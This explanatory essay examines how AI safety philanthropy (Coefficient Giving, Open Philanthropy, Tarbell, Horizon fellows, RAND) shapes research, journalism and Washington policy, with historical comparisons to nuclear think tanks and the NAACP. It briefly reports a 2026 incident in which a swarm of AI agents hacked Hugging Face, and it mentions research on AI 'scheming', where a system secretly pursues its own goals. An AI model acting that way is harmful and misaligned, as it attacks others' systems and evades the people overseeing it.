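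Coefficient gained a more dramatic example in July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to analyse the breach, including Redwood Research, which Coefficient had helped to start. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that its early bets on AI safety had "aged really well". Berger and the appeal both naturally pick out successes, so a donor who wants to judge Coefficient's record would also need to know how many early bets failed.

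A funder's associations can also damage its standing. Coefficient grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. The movement's reputation fell sharply after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, as FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of its biggest donors. Berger still supports the movement's goal but told Smith that the label had taken "a lot of reputational hits". Coefficient also had trouble with the press, including a series of critical stories in Politico, which had reported on its links to policy fellows in 2023. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that Coefficient hired experienced political communications staff and changed its name in the months before December 2025.

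### When the name counts against a grantee

A grant can make a group look more competent but less independent. Suppose an aide to a conservative senator wants an independent witness. The aide believes that half of all policy groups are independent and the other half repeat the main funder's views, and guesses that the funder backs 20% of the independent groups and 60% of the others. After learning that a group has a grant from this funder, the aide puts the chance that it is independent at 25%, down from 50%. The aide's guesses may be badly wrong, but the group still loses its chance to testify.

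David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, encouraged this kind of suspicion in November 2025 when he accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of using $1 billion from effective altruist billionaires to turn Americans against AI (Roytburg, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, 2025). He argued that "propaganda money" had reshaped American opinion, citing a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

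The two countries differ in their media, politics, labour markets and recent economic growth, so the poll cannot isolate the effect of donations. A better test would compare opinion before and after the spending, or among people who did and did not encounter the material it paid for. Sacks also has his own interests as an investor and has long argued for light regulation.

Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential but poses unprecedented risks, and that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. It disputed Sacks's picture of its views but did not address the sums. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, which the billionaires don't talk about. If Adelstein is right, this counts heavily against Sacks, because a successful propaganda campaign should have made the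 public share the donors' fears.

### What the billions include

Sacks got the $1 billion figure from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who researches technology and culture and maps the organisations concerned with existential risk from AI (the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future). Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, and concluded that the movement was "a top down one". In October 2026 a new version of the map put the total at nearly $3 billion.

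A total of $3 billion is plausible given the $3.5 billion in Manifund's database. Coefficient's share is less certain. It reportedly gave about $850 million to AI work through the end of 2025 and is expected to give more than $1 billion in 2026. Its share would be roughly 30% to 60%, depending on how much of its 2026 giving the total includes.

But the total is a poor measure of propaganda. The earlier $1 billion covered efforts to study the risk as well as reduce it, and for most of the sector's history its funders paid mainly for technical research. A grant to a university laboratory that tests whether models deceive their users is not a publicity campaign, even if its results alarm people. Weiss-Blatt's map also covers hundreds of separate organisations, from university laboratories to blogs. Their shared funding and similar language may come from coordination, or from a funder choosing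 groups that already agreed with it.

Any map of one side's money also leaves out what the other side spends. According to Tofel's *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026), OpenAI spent about as much on one congressional primary in Manhattan in spring 2026 as it had given newsrooms over several years through the Lenfest Institute, a journalism nonprofit.

### Money for AI journalism

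Journalism is a hard case because reporters are supposed to examine the whole debate, including its funders. In October 2026 Tarbell pledged to spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027 (Tani, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, 2026). The first grants were $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton made in partnership with NPR, the American public broadcaster, and $250,000 for an NPR team that covers power and influence. Tarbell's earlier grants totaled only about $400,000 over four years, in amounts of $1,000 to $20,000 (Abu-Fadel, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, 2026). Most of the new grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000.

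Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, describes two firewalls, one between donors and Tarbell's work and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Roose said Tarbell had not interfered when Newton worked with it before. These accounts come from people who benefit from the arrangement. Tani's outlet, Semafor, ended its agreement with a Tarbell fellow after a few weeks, but Tani also found that the fellows had produced real scoops. Some of their stories were positive about AI, and others criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic.

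A firewall protects how a reporter writes a story, but it does not affect which reporting jobs exist. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the new programme's priorities, which include accountability reporting on leading AI companies, lobbying, AI incidents, developments in China, and AI's effects on work. An investigation of lobbying could cover the philanthropies behind AI safety, but the list does not name them as a subject, although it does name the companies.

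Critics have looked for the donors' influence in the stories themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. It did not compare them with articles by other AI reporters. Many of its examples, such as cheating, deepfakes, biased models and the energy use of data centres, also worry people with no ties to effective altruism. The Washington Examiner also acknowledged that negative headlines attract more readers, which would push any reporter toward similar coverage. Crosson replied that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy. Comparing the fellows' topics and corrections with those of colleagues on the same desks would be a much better test of whether donors influence the coverage.

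In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately that Tarbell had paid the reporter and that one of Tarbell's donors, the Future of Life Institute, appeared in the story. NBC added a disclosure. The institute's $150,000 is only about 0.6% of what Tarbell has received to date, but readers had good reason to want to know about the funding.

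OpenAI also pays for journalism. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the company has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the past few years, by Tofel's count, and that in September 2026 it promised the Lenfest Institute's AI fellowships another $10 million, half of it in product credits. Tofel, who has consulted for Lenfest, trusts editors to stay independent but warns that larger sums make it more tempting to go easy on the donor. His warning applies equally to Tarbell's grants.

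### What a funding tie can show

A funding tie is a reason to suspect bias, and a biased source's opinion deserves less weight. Suppose an official thinks a proposed rule has a 50% chance of making AI safer. One institute endorses 90% of rules that work and 30% of rules that do not, so its endorsement should raise the official's estimate to 75%. Another institute endorses every rule its funder likes, whether or not the rule works, so its endorsement should leave the estimate at 50%, but gives the official no reason to lower it. Adelstein made the same point about AI risk, arguing that the agreement of some wealthy people "isn't an argument against it". Even if donors had produced all of the public's distrust of AI, as Sacks believes, that would not settle how dangerous AI is.

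Funding matters least when others can check a claim for themselves. The letters would show whether OpenAI sent those legal threats, whoever paid the reporter. Funding matters more when readers have to rely on someone's judgement, as with a forecast of when AI will become dangerous or a safety evaluation by people with ties to Anthropic wealth. It matters most for work that nobody produced, because fact-checking can't reveal a story that a newsroom never assigned.

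A funding tie can also make honest praise less useful. In its 2025 appeal, Coefficient cited an award that Roose, writing for the New York Times, had given Epoch AI in 2024. Roose's podcast received its Tarbell grant about two years after the award, so the grant cannot explain it. If Roose praised Epoch today, an outsider could less easily rule out the grant as the reason, because Coefficient supplies most of Tarbell's money.

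Disclosure helps only if it names the original donor. Tofel advises newsrooms that build AI tools with an AI company's money to name the company, not just the intermediary that passed the money on. By that standard, NPR would tell its audience about Coefficient as well as Tarbell.

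## How do funders give grantees access to people, jobs and officials?

A good policy report can go unread because its author doesn't know which official to send it to. Funders often know, since they talk to most groups in the field and to the donors, employers and officials around it. Their staff pass on contacts informally, and funders also pay for organised ways to meet people, such as fellowships. An introduction takes a funder very little effort, but a newcomer may need years to make the same contact alone.

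### The routes in

When Open Philanthropy advertised a fellowship in 2021 for work on AI or biotechnology policy in Washington, it described in detail how it would introduce fellows to employers. After training, each fellow would discuss possible employers one-on-one, meet people who had worked for them, get comments on writing samples, and then be introduced to the hiring manager. A program officer who informally does the same for a grantee has no published criteria to follow, and people the officer has never met don't get the introduction and probably never hear about it.

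The host of an invitation-only meeting chooses who attends. Open Philanthropy planned regular meetings between its fellows and senior policy leaders, who might remember a fellow when a job came up. People who aren't invited to such a meeting may be able to read a summary, but they cannot join the discussion or follow it up.

Fellowships are more open, because anyone eligible can apply. Open Philanthropy's staff chose the fellows with help from outside advisers. Getting selected was probably harder than finding an office afterwards. According to Open Philanthropy, TechCongress, an older programme that places technologists in Congress, received seven offers for each of its fellows in 2020. Rejected applicants therefore lost access to offices that were competing for expert staff they did not have to pay.

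Career advice reaches more people, though advisers still choose whom to help most. *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, a job advertisement from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, describes a remote programme that offers mentoring, help with applications and grants of up to $100,000 a person. Horizon, which took over Open Philanthropy's fellowship, had approved 15 of these grants by early 2026. Other help depends on knowing where to look. *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, a notice on an effective altruism website, advertises a fellowship at the think tank RAND. *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), from the research group GovAI, links to a form for recommending candidates. The form helps people who already know someone in the field.

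The operator of a shared office decides who can work there. OpenAI let people on its pilot safety fellowship work either remotely or at Constellation, a workspace in Berkeley, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Researchers who work elsewhere can read the same papers, but they miss the lunchtime talk about who is hiring and what funders want.

Funders and officials also make joint announcements, and they agree on the priorities and participants beforehand. A group that wasn't in those talks can apply for money later, but it can no longer influence what the money is for.

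One funder can support several stages of the same career. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) began with support from Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. IAPS now offers its fellows access to its professional network, and its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* lists RAND among the places where former fellows have found jobs. RAND has also received money from Open Philanthropy.

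### How a community trains its own experts

Ahmed and colleagues studied this kind of network in a 2024 *First Monday* paper on how people concerned about AI risk had built and maintained a field through their social, intellectual and organisational practices. They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (a philosophy that gives great weight to the far future) had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Its "epistemic culture" is the habits by which members decide which questions matter, what counts as evidence and whom to believe.

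The study is descriptive. The researchers traced the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety as ideas, then analysed four mechanisms that develop and spread them:

- Online community-building combines web forums with career advice, so a student who comes to read about AI risk may leave with a list of jobs.
- Forecasting puts dates and probabilities on the arrival of powerful AI, which members can use to decide what is urgent.
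- Research papers turn moral concerns into technical problems.
- Prize competitions pay people, including newcomers, to work on questions the sponsors have chosen.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models and spends free time on safety papers. The student chooses each step freely, but gets much of their reading, advice and social contact from one community. Money speeds up this process. The researchers cite the FTX Future Fund, whose 2022 grants strengthened the community and spread its ideas, and note that the community continued after the fund collapsed.

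Ahmed and colleagues, who write as critics, argue that the AI safety community has fused its moral convictions with its claims to knowledge, so anyone who wants to judge the claims has to understand the culture. The editors of the journal's special issue complained more broadly that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" seemed to limit what could appear in computer science publications (Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* later drew on Ahmed and colleagues to argue that this community's culture drives much of today's research and policymaking.

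The paper does not cover parallel communities, including the AI ethics researchers who concentrate on present harms. It therefore can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields, which also have their own conferences, patrons and career ladders. The AI safety community's replies to the paper had little substance. One early reader complained that the abstract was hard to read and had no clear takeaway, but this complaint doesn't address the paper's argument.

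Most academics dismissed AI alignment as fringe until quite recently, the computer scientist David Krueger says in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late-2025 article in Transformer, which Coefficient Giving mostly funds. University departments have since become much more interested, and applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. But funders are also paying for more of the recruitment. Coefficient's capacity-building team had 11 staff and gave more than $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. That is equivalent to more than a third of the AI safety giving Manifund counted for Coefficient that year.

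### Horizon's fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised where they worked. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading an inquiry into AI regulation, and each of his three main allies on the subject had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI development, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay for such placements.

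Many of Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest. Critics also feared that the network would draw Congress's attention towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain companies immediately.

In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, responded that Horizon took no policy positions, that fellows and their hosts chose the work, and that Horizon would refuse money from donors who seemed to want particular policy outcomes. He added that some people who had worked at AI companies were quite critical of them. Some of the fellows' projects had little to do with AI takeover, such as auditing AI tools for equity and helping to run a federal programme for free COVID tests.

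Open Philanthropy was closely involved in the first cohort, although Zwetsloot also said it had been hands-off from the beginning. It advertised the programme under its own name, said it would choose the fellows with outside advisers, and kept a say in whether placements were renewed. It recommended $2.87 million for that cohort, which it listed as 15 people, or about $191,000 a fellow. Open Philanthropy had set the programme's purpose, but it could still have been largely hands-off if Zwetsloot made the daily decisions.

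That purpose affected who was likely to apply. The 2021 advertisement sought people with interest or expertise in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI, biosecurity and related technologies. An engineer worried mainly about wrongful arrests caused by face recognition was a less obvious candidate. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology, but a funder can influence which concerns reach a senator's office just by defining a fellowship's subject.

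Effective altruists disagreed about the criticism. In comments on Calum's forum post *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*, several people accused Politico of bad faith or of ignoring years of published argument about AI risk. One commenter thought the conflict-of-interest charge "very reasonable", given Open Philanthropy's investments, board seats and family ties, but guessed with 70% confidence that Horizon would look no riskier than other foundations and companies that court Congress. The commenter asked for a comparison, which would have tested the criticism better than the rest of the exchange did.

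Lazzaro's figures allow a crude comparison with corporate lobbying. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times the cost of Open Philanthropy's first cohort of fellows. But the difference in spending probably overstates the difference in influence, because fellows already work on a senator's staff, while lobbyists have to ask that staff for a meeting.

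Horizon has grown a good deal since the controversy. By early 2026 more than 80 fellows had taken up placements and it was preparing another 35, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate*, another job advertisement. It then recruited for 2027, with an August deadline, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* reports 15 fellows for 2026, all in Congress.

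Horizon has also placed fellows with both parties. In *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, the Washington Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. One fellow worked for Jim Banks, a Republican senator who introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Banks's office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Many national security hawks support chip controls for their own reasons, so the bill is weak evidence of Horizon's influence.

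These connections can outlast the grant. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that everyone who had completed Horizon's fellowship stayed in policy or public service. Once a government office pays a former fellow's salary, Horizon's donors have no financial hold over that person, but by funding Horizon they helped determine who was in a position to get the job.

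Outsiders can identify Horizon's fellows more easily than its donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $10.9 million in 2024 from National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable. Both manage charitable accounts for other people, so the filings do not name the original donors. The public has to rely on Horizon's assurance that none of these donors wanted a particular policy.

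### RAND and the executive order

RAND, which has advised the American government since the 1940s, had a more direct role in policy. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI, particularly for the section requiring developers of powerful models to report on training and safety tests. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reports spokesman Jeffrey Hiday's reply that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results. A RAND spokesperson described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

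Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates a gift of $10.5 million to October 2023, the month Biden signed his executive order on AI. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend the gift, and put some of it into training people for technology policy. RAND must have done at least some of its drafting for the order before the order was nearly finished. Open Philanthropy's earlier gift, in April, is therefore a likelier source of money for the drafting, even though the timing of the October gift looks suspicious. Neither gift is known to have paid for it.

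Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, put RAND's total from Open Philanthropy that year at $16 million in a hostile letter to Matheny in September 2024. He pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress. RAND may have influenced the order, but officials could have heard the same ideas from others. Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, but its own money came mainly from Good Ventures.

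Matheny had worked in the White House as a senior technology and national security official, and so did not need a funder's introduction there. Matheny had also founded the Georgetown research centre, financed by Open Philanthropy, where Zwetsloot later worked, and served on Horizon's advisory board. RAND hosted Horizon fellows. In this case the funder probably created few of the contacts, but it gave well-connected people more staff and time to use their contacts.

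President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the funding continued. RAND received another $2.5 million that May, again for Matheny to allocate, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records a further $6 million for the centre that does much of this work. The centre is now called the Center on AI, Security, and Technology, according to the machine-written Longterm Wiki.

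### Ten foundations and the vice president

Public-interest technology funders have sought access to government too. In November 2023, days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, ten foundations joined Vice President Kamala Harris to announce more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. The Ford Foundation published the list, which also included MacArthur, Omidyar Network, Mozilla, Open Society and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The funders promised to align their grants with five needs that Harris had identified: protecting democracy and rights, innovating in the public interest, helping workers, making AI companies more accountable, and developing international rules.

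The foundations did not say how much of the $200 million was new, and they described their examples as ongoing work built on years of investment. They also did not say whether Harris had chosen the five needs alone or with their advice. They planned to meet people from several sectors the following year but offered no way to apply to attend, so a tenants' group that none of the ten had funded would have needed someone to get it invited.

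Omidyar Network also publicly backed the administration's policy. Its *Biden Administration made two announcements on AI* (2023) called the executive order "appropriately ambitious" and counted the organization among the order's loudest supporters. That support helps a grantee who wants to meet the officials responsible for the order, but may hurt one who wants to work with their opponents. A connection to Harris's office lost most of its value when she left office in January 2025.

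This was access through philanthropy as much as Horizon's fellowships were. It was easier to see because the foundations published their names and a total, and the announcement did not involve paying anyone to work in a government office. The two groups of funders also overlap, as Packard joined the announcement with Harris and funded Horizon the next year.

### Whether tight networks weaken the field

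Transformer argued that AI safety's funders and researchers live and work so close together, in a few buildings in a few cities, that they can mistake groupthink for truth. Some of these ties extend to government. For example, the head of safety at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Transformer's sources said that people generally handled such conflicts of interest in good faith, but outsiders have little way to check this.

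The article also gives examples of ideas that may have spread too easily. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed a surge of interest in one kind of interpretability research to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers, although companies did much of that research themselves. Other researchers worried about studies of "scheming", where an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They noted that most of the papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon and so might read too much into a model's behaviour.

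People inside the network have practical reasons to rely on it. Alex Altair, who recently recruited for a small research team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to consider someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Conferences take about three months at the fastest to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that three months was like three years elsewhere. Trust also lets researchers share unfinished or sensitive results.

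Funders can end up excluding strangers, even when strangers are better on average, because acquaintances are quicker to vet. Suppose a program officer has 100 hours to find new grantees. Vetting takes one hour for an acquaintance and ten for a stranger, and 10% of the acquaintances deserve a grant, compared with 20% of the strangers. The officer will find one good grantee for every 10 hours spent on acquaintances, but only one for every 50 hours spent on strangers, so it makes sense to start with acquaintances. But if the officer has only 40 acquaintances to vet, 60 hours remain for strangers. A faster way to assess strangers' work would then be useful, especially to a funder whose budget is growing quickly.

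A reader commenting on the Transformer article thought its criticism applied much less to AI governance research. The reader pointed out that most MATS scholars publish at mainstream conferences, and that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* had worked closely with sceptics who regard AI as a normal technology. Governance groups have to persuade officials who do not share their assumptions, which should expose weak arguments. But careers linking Open Philanthropy, the Georgetown centre, Horizon and RAND show that governance has its own tight network, at least in Washington.

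People outside the main hubs have more trouble getting access. In 2026 a practitioner argued that people in cities such as Lagos, Nairobi, Jakarta and São Paulo were drafting governance frameworks and teaching AI literacy without salaries, and could not reach the networks that lead to donors. The practitioner said funders ask whether they can verify a person through channels they already trust, when they should ask whether the work is valuable. The practitioner also estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. If those evaluators know the same people, funders with larger budgets may just send more money to the same places.

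The argument included no data on how many capable people funders miss, or on how often applicants from these cities are rejected. But the barriers are easy to find. Open Philanthropy's original fellowship required the right to work in the United States and a move to Washington, and IAPS still begins its fellowship with two weeks there in person. Remote programmes remove the cost of moving, but a researcher in Nairobi still needs someone to read their work. The practitioner proposed that funders judge essays and draft policies directly and send scouts to find people, as sports teams do. A scout could visit Nairobi, read a draft law and talk to the officials who used it, without needing a reference from someone in Berkeley.

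## Do grantees change what they say and do to suit funders?

A grantee that gets its money, reputation and contacts from one foundation has a lot to lose by annoying it. The grantee can guess what the foundation's staff want and provide it without being asked, so the staff don't need to threaten anyone. This is anticipatory compliance, and it can take at least five forms.

A researcher who wanted to study how landlords use software to screen tenants may study engineered pathogens instead, because there is more money for that. A group may relabel its old programme on police databases "AI accountability". It may tell a funder that its briefing changed a bill, although the bill's sponsor never opened the briefing. It may cut a paragraph that criticises the funder, or exaggerate how much it differs from a similar group applying to the same foundation.

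Relabelling the programme matters less than leaving the study of tenants unwritten, because the relabelled programme may carry on exactly as before. The deleted paragraph is the hardest change to detect, because there is no record of it outside the office.

Grantees can also change course for good reasons. A program officer who has read fifty proposals on a subject may point out a flaw that the applicant missed, and the applicant may be persuaded. By contrast, a grantee that is merely complying would have made a different change for a funder with different opinions.

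### Telling influence from selection

Agreement between a funder and its grantees is very weak evidence that the grantees changed their views to suit the funder, because it can result from selection alone. Suppose 100 groups apply to a foundation and 40 of them share its view of AI. If it funds 30 of those 40 and 5 of the other 60, then 30 of its 35 grantees (86%) agree with it, even though nobody changed their mind.

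Now suppose two of the five dissenters adopt the funder's view to keep their grants. Agreement rises to 32 out of 35, or 91%. An outsider who sees only the 91% cannot tell that 30 of those groups already agreed with the funder and two gave in.

Asking applicants for their views on the day they apply would help, but it could still miss most of the influence. If 10 of the 40 sympathetic groups adopted the funder's view only after reading its call for proposals, then the prospect of money changed five times as many groups as the grants did, and it did so before the applicants were asked.

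Stronger evidence would include what groups wrote before the funder entered the field. Researchers could also compare groups that narrowly won a grant with groups that narrowly missed one. If the two sets held similar views beforehand and diverged afterwards, the grant is the likely cause. Foundations have the scores and notes needed for this comparison.

Another test is to see who follows when a funder changes its mind. If grantees adapt to suit funders, those with plenty of other money should follow more slowly than those with none. The test works only if nothing else gave grantees a reason to change at the same time. Funders and grantees in AI safety both turned towards policy after the release of ChatGPT, for example, but the release gave both of them a reason to do so. Private letters and candid interviews can reveal motives more directly, at least for the people who wrote the letters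 or agreed to talk.

### What nuclear policy analysts admit

Some of the most candid interviews come from research on nuclear weapons policy. Scholars there had long suspected that experts kept within narrow limits because money and influence went to institutions that supported the existing nuclear order and not to those that departed from it. *No such thing as a free donation?* (Egeland and Pelopidas, 2022) tested this by surveying the funding of 45 of the world's top foreign policy think tanks and interviewing analysts and grant managers.

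All 45 acknowledged receiving money from nuclear arms contractors, from governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence, or both, according to the pair's summary, *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*. Funders who want to abolish nuclear weapons gave a minuscule amount by comparison.

Outright censorship was rare. One analyst described a project that ended after a major funder intervened. According to Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023), another told the researchers that a government protected by an ally's nuclear weapons had bankrupted a think tank by abruptly withdrawing its funding. This analyst was sure the motive was political, because the think tank had published a lot of critical work on deterrence.

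Most of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves, tailoring arguments or avoiding topics so as not to offend current or prospective funders. All of them considered self-censorship a serious problem for their field, and several feared that bold proposals for disarmament would scare funders off. The grant managers gave similar accounts. One explained that recipients know they may lose their next grant if they are "very disloyal". Another, at a company that helps produce nuclear weapon systems, hoped that grantees would hesitate before saying anything harmful to the company, and admitted to having little interest in their research.

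This is good evidence that funders have influence, because analysts look worse for admitting that they softened their work, and their funders described the same pressure. It is much weaker evidence of how large that influence is. Most of the think tanks do not disclose the size of each donation, so Egeland and Pelopidas could not check whether those more dependent on the money self-censored more. All 45 took the money, so the survey had no unfunded think tanks for comparison. Analysts with a grievance may also have been more willing to talk than contented ones.

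Egeland and Pelopidas consider selection more important than self-censorship. On a panel recorded in the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025), Pelopidas responded to the common defence that analysts believe what they write. Pelopidas granted that they probably do, but said that think tanks hire people whose opinions fit what funders expect. Pelopidas calls this "perspective filtering". It blurs the line between selection and influence, because the think tank changes whom it employs to suit the funder even though no analyst changes their mind.

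Filtering can distort a debate even when everyone in it is sincere. In the invented example, 40% of applicants shared the funder's view, but 86% of the groups that got money did. An official who heard only from funded groups would think the view had more than twice as much support as it had among people working on the subject.

It is less clear how far readers should distrust these think tanks. According to Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of a think tank critical of military spending, the 2022 article advised scholars and journalists to stop treating institutions that accept large donations from vested interests as research bodies and to think of them as public relations operations. In their own, milder summary, the pair write that they value and rely on the work of many of these think tanks, and worry mainly about the make-up of the field as a whole. The milder position fits the interviews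 better, because an analyst who avoids some topics may still be accurate about the rest.

Unlike an arms contractor, a foundation concerned about AI usually does not profit from the policies its grantees study, so it has one less motive to demand loyalty. But the analysts were afraid of losing their next grant, and a foundation with strong convictions could cause the same fear without meaning to. Its staff can at least tell grantees that they welcome disagreement, and grantees are more likely to believe this if they have seen the foundation renew a critic's grant.

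### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

Old letters are useful evidence because people wrote them while the money was still at stake, whereas interviews depend on memory and candour. *The Price of Civil Rights* (Francis, 2019) draws on the archives of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the American civil rights organisation, and of its biggest early funder, the Garland Fund. The fund began in 1922, when Charles Garland, a young man who thought it wrong to inherit about $1 million, let a board of radicals and reformers give it away. Francis argues that the fund shifted the NAACP's focus from lynching and mob violence to segregated schools, the campaign that led to the Supreme Court's 1954 decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*. She calls this "movement capture".

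Francis coded about 320 sets of NAACP board minutes from 1911 to 1940. In every year up to 1931, the board gave more attention to racial violence than to labour, education or voting. Its attention to education then rose sharply. The minutes cover the years before and after the grant, and studies of funders seldom have such a record.

The fund's rules changed shortly before the NAACP's priorities did. Garland had told the directors not to control the policy of any group they supported. Their first grants to the NAACP, in 1922 and 1923, helped it campaign for a federal law against lynching. But in May 1929 the board stopped accepting applications and decided to consider only projects that its members or committees sponsored.

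James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and was the fund's only Black director, had advised the fund in 1924 to put anti-lynching work first. Equal funding for Black schools was the last of his five recommendations. In 1929 a fund committee proposed a campaign costing about $300,000, with $10,000 for anti-lynching work, the smallest item in the budget. The plan the board approved in 1930, by six votes to five, had no programme on racial violence and offered $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railway cars, juries and housing.

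The letters behind that plan are the closest thing in the archive to a record of compliance. Walter White of the NAACP had to supply a programme and a budget, and the fund's treasurer, the lawyer Morris Ernst, complained that he was slow. White replied that the NAACP had already set out the costs, and that if Ernst would explain what he wanted, "I will give you what you want". White then sent a draft along the lines Ernst had suggested and added that he had "no pride of authorship". Francis interprets White's delays as quiet resistance, but White could also have been irritated that Ernst kept asking for the same figures.

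White was in a poor position to refuse. Before the Garland Fund, no foundation and no donor of $1,000 or more had supported the NAACP. The promised $100,000 was more than ninety times the size of the NAACP's legal defence fund in 1924. The stock market crash shrank the grant to barely $30,000, according to Witt (2022), in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*. The shortage narrowed the campaign again in 1934, when the NAACP's new lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, had $10,000 to spend on schools and transport. He judged that this could not pay for national campaigns on both, and chose schools.

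Several leading scholars have followed Francis, but Witt, a legal historian at Yale, disagrees. *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (Dan Ernst, 2020) summarises a published debate in which Witt contended that the NAACP's leaders subtly took over the fund's money for an agenda they already had. Some of Francis's own evidence supports Witt. Johnson sat on the committee that wrote the plans, and his 1924 report had asked for a legal defence fund. In the final plan, the committee also urged the fund to stop supporting unions, until then its favourite cause, and spend everything on the rights of Black Americans. Directors who had always put labour first gave up a lot by agreeing. Garland complained that the gifts to the NAACP were not radical enough.

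Other historians trace the schools campaign to W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine and published a study of school funding in the 1920s. Francis replies that Du Bois was losing influence by then and championed many other causes. The Garland Fund had also paid for the study with a $5,000 grant, so the study is weak evidence that interest in the schools arose independently of the fund.

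Francis accepts that the NAACP acted strategically but thinks this explanation leaves out how little choice a Black organisation had when white people controlled most of the country's wealth. Her account and Witt's conflict less than the argument over capture suggests. The NAACP probably persuaded the fund to spend its last money on Black civil rights, and the fund probably had the larger say over which rights came first. The letters support that narrower claim well, but they are weaker evidence that $30,000 explains the NAACP's priorities for the rest of the century, since its lawyers' later victories in school cases gave it its own reasons to continue.

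Whether the lawsuits were worthwhile is a separate question. *The Radical Fund Behind Brown* (2025), a review of Witt's book on the fund, calls it "facile" to complain that the lawsuits achieved little worth celebrating. An organisation can do very valuable work that it would not have chosen for itself and still leave other work undone as a result.

### What is known about AI

Community organisations that join AI projects describe similar pressure. For *Come to us first* (2024), Lin, Karusala and colleagues interviewed 16 people from nonprofits, international organisations and government services about 14 "AI for social good" projects. The projects covered areas such as humanitarian aid, agriculture, health and misinformation, and the organisations' technical partners were universities, companies and fellowship programmes.

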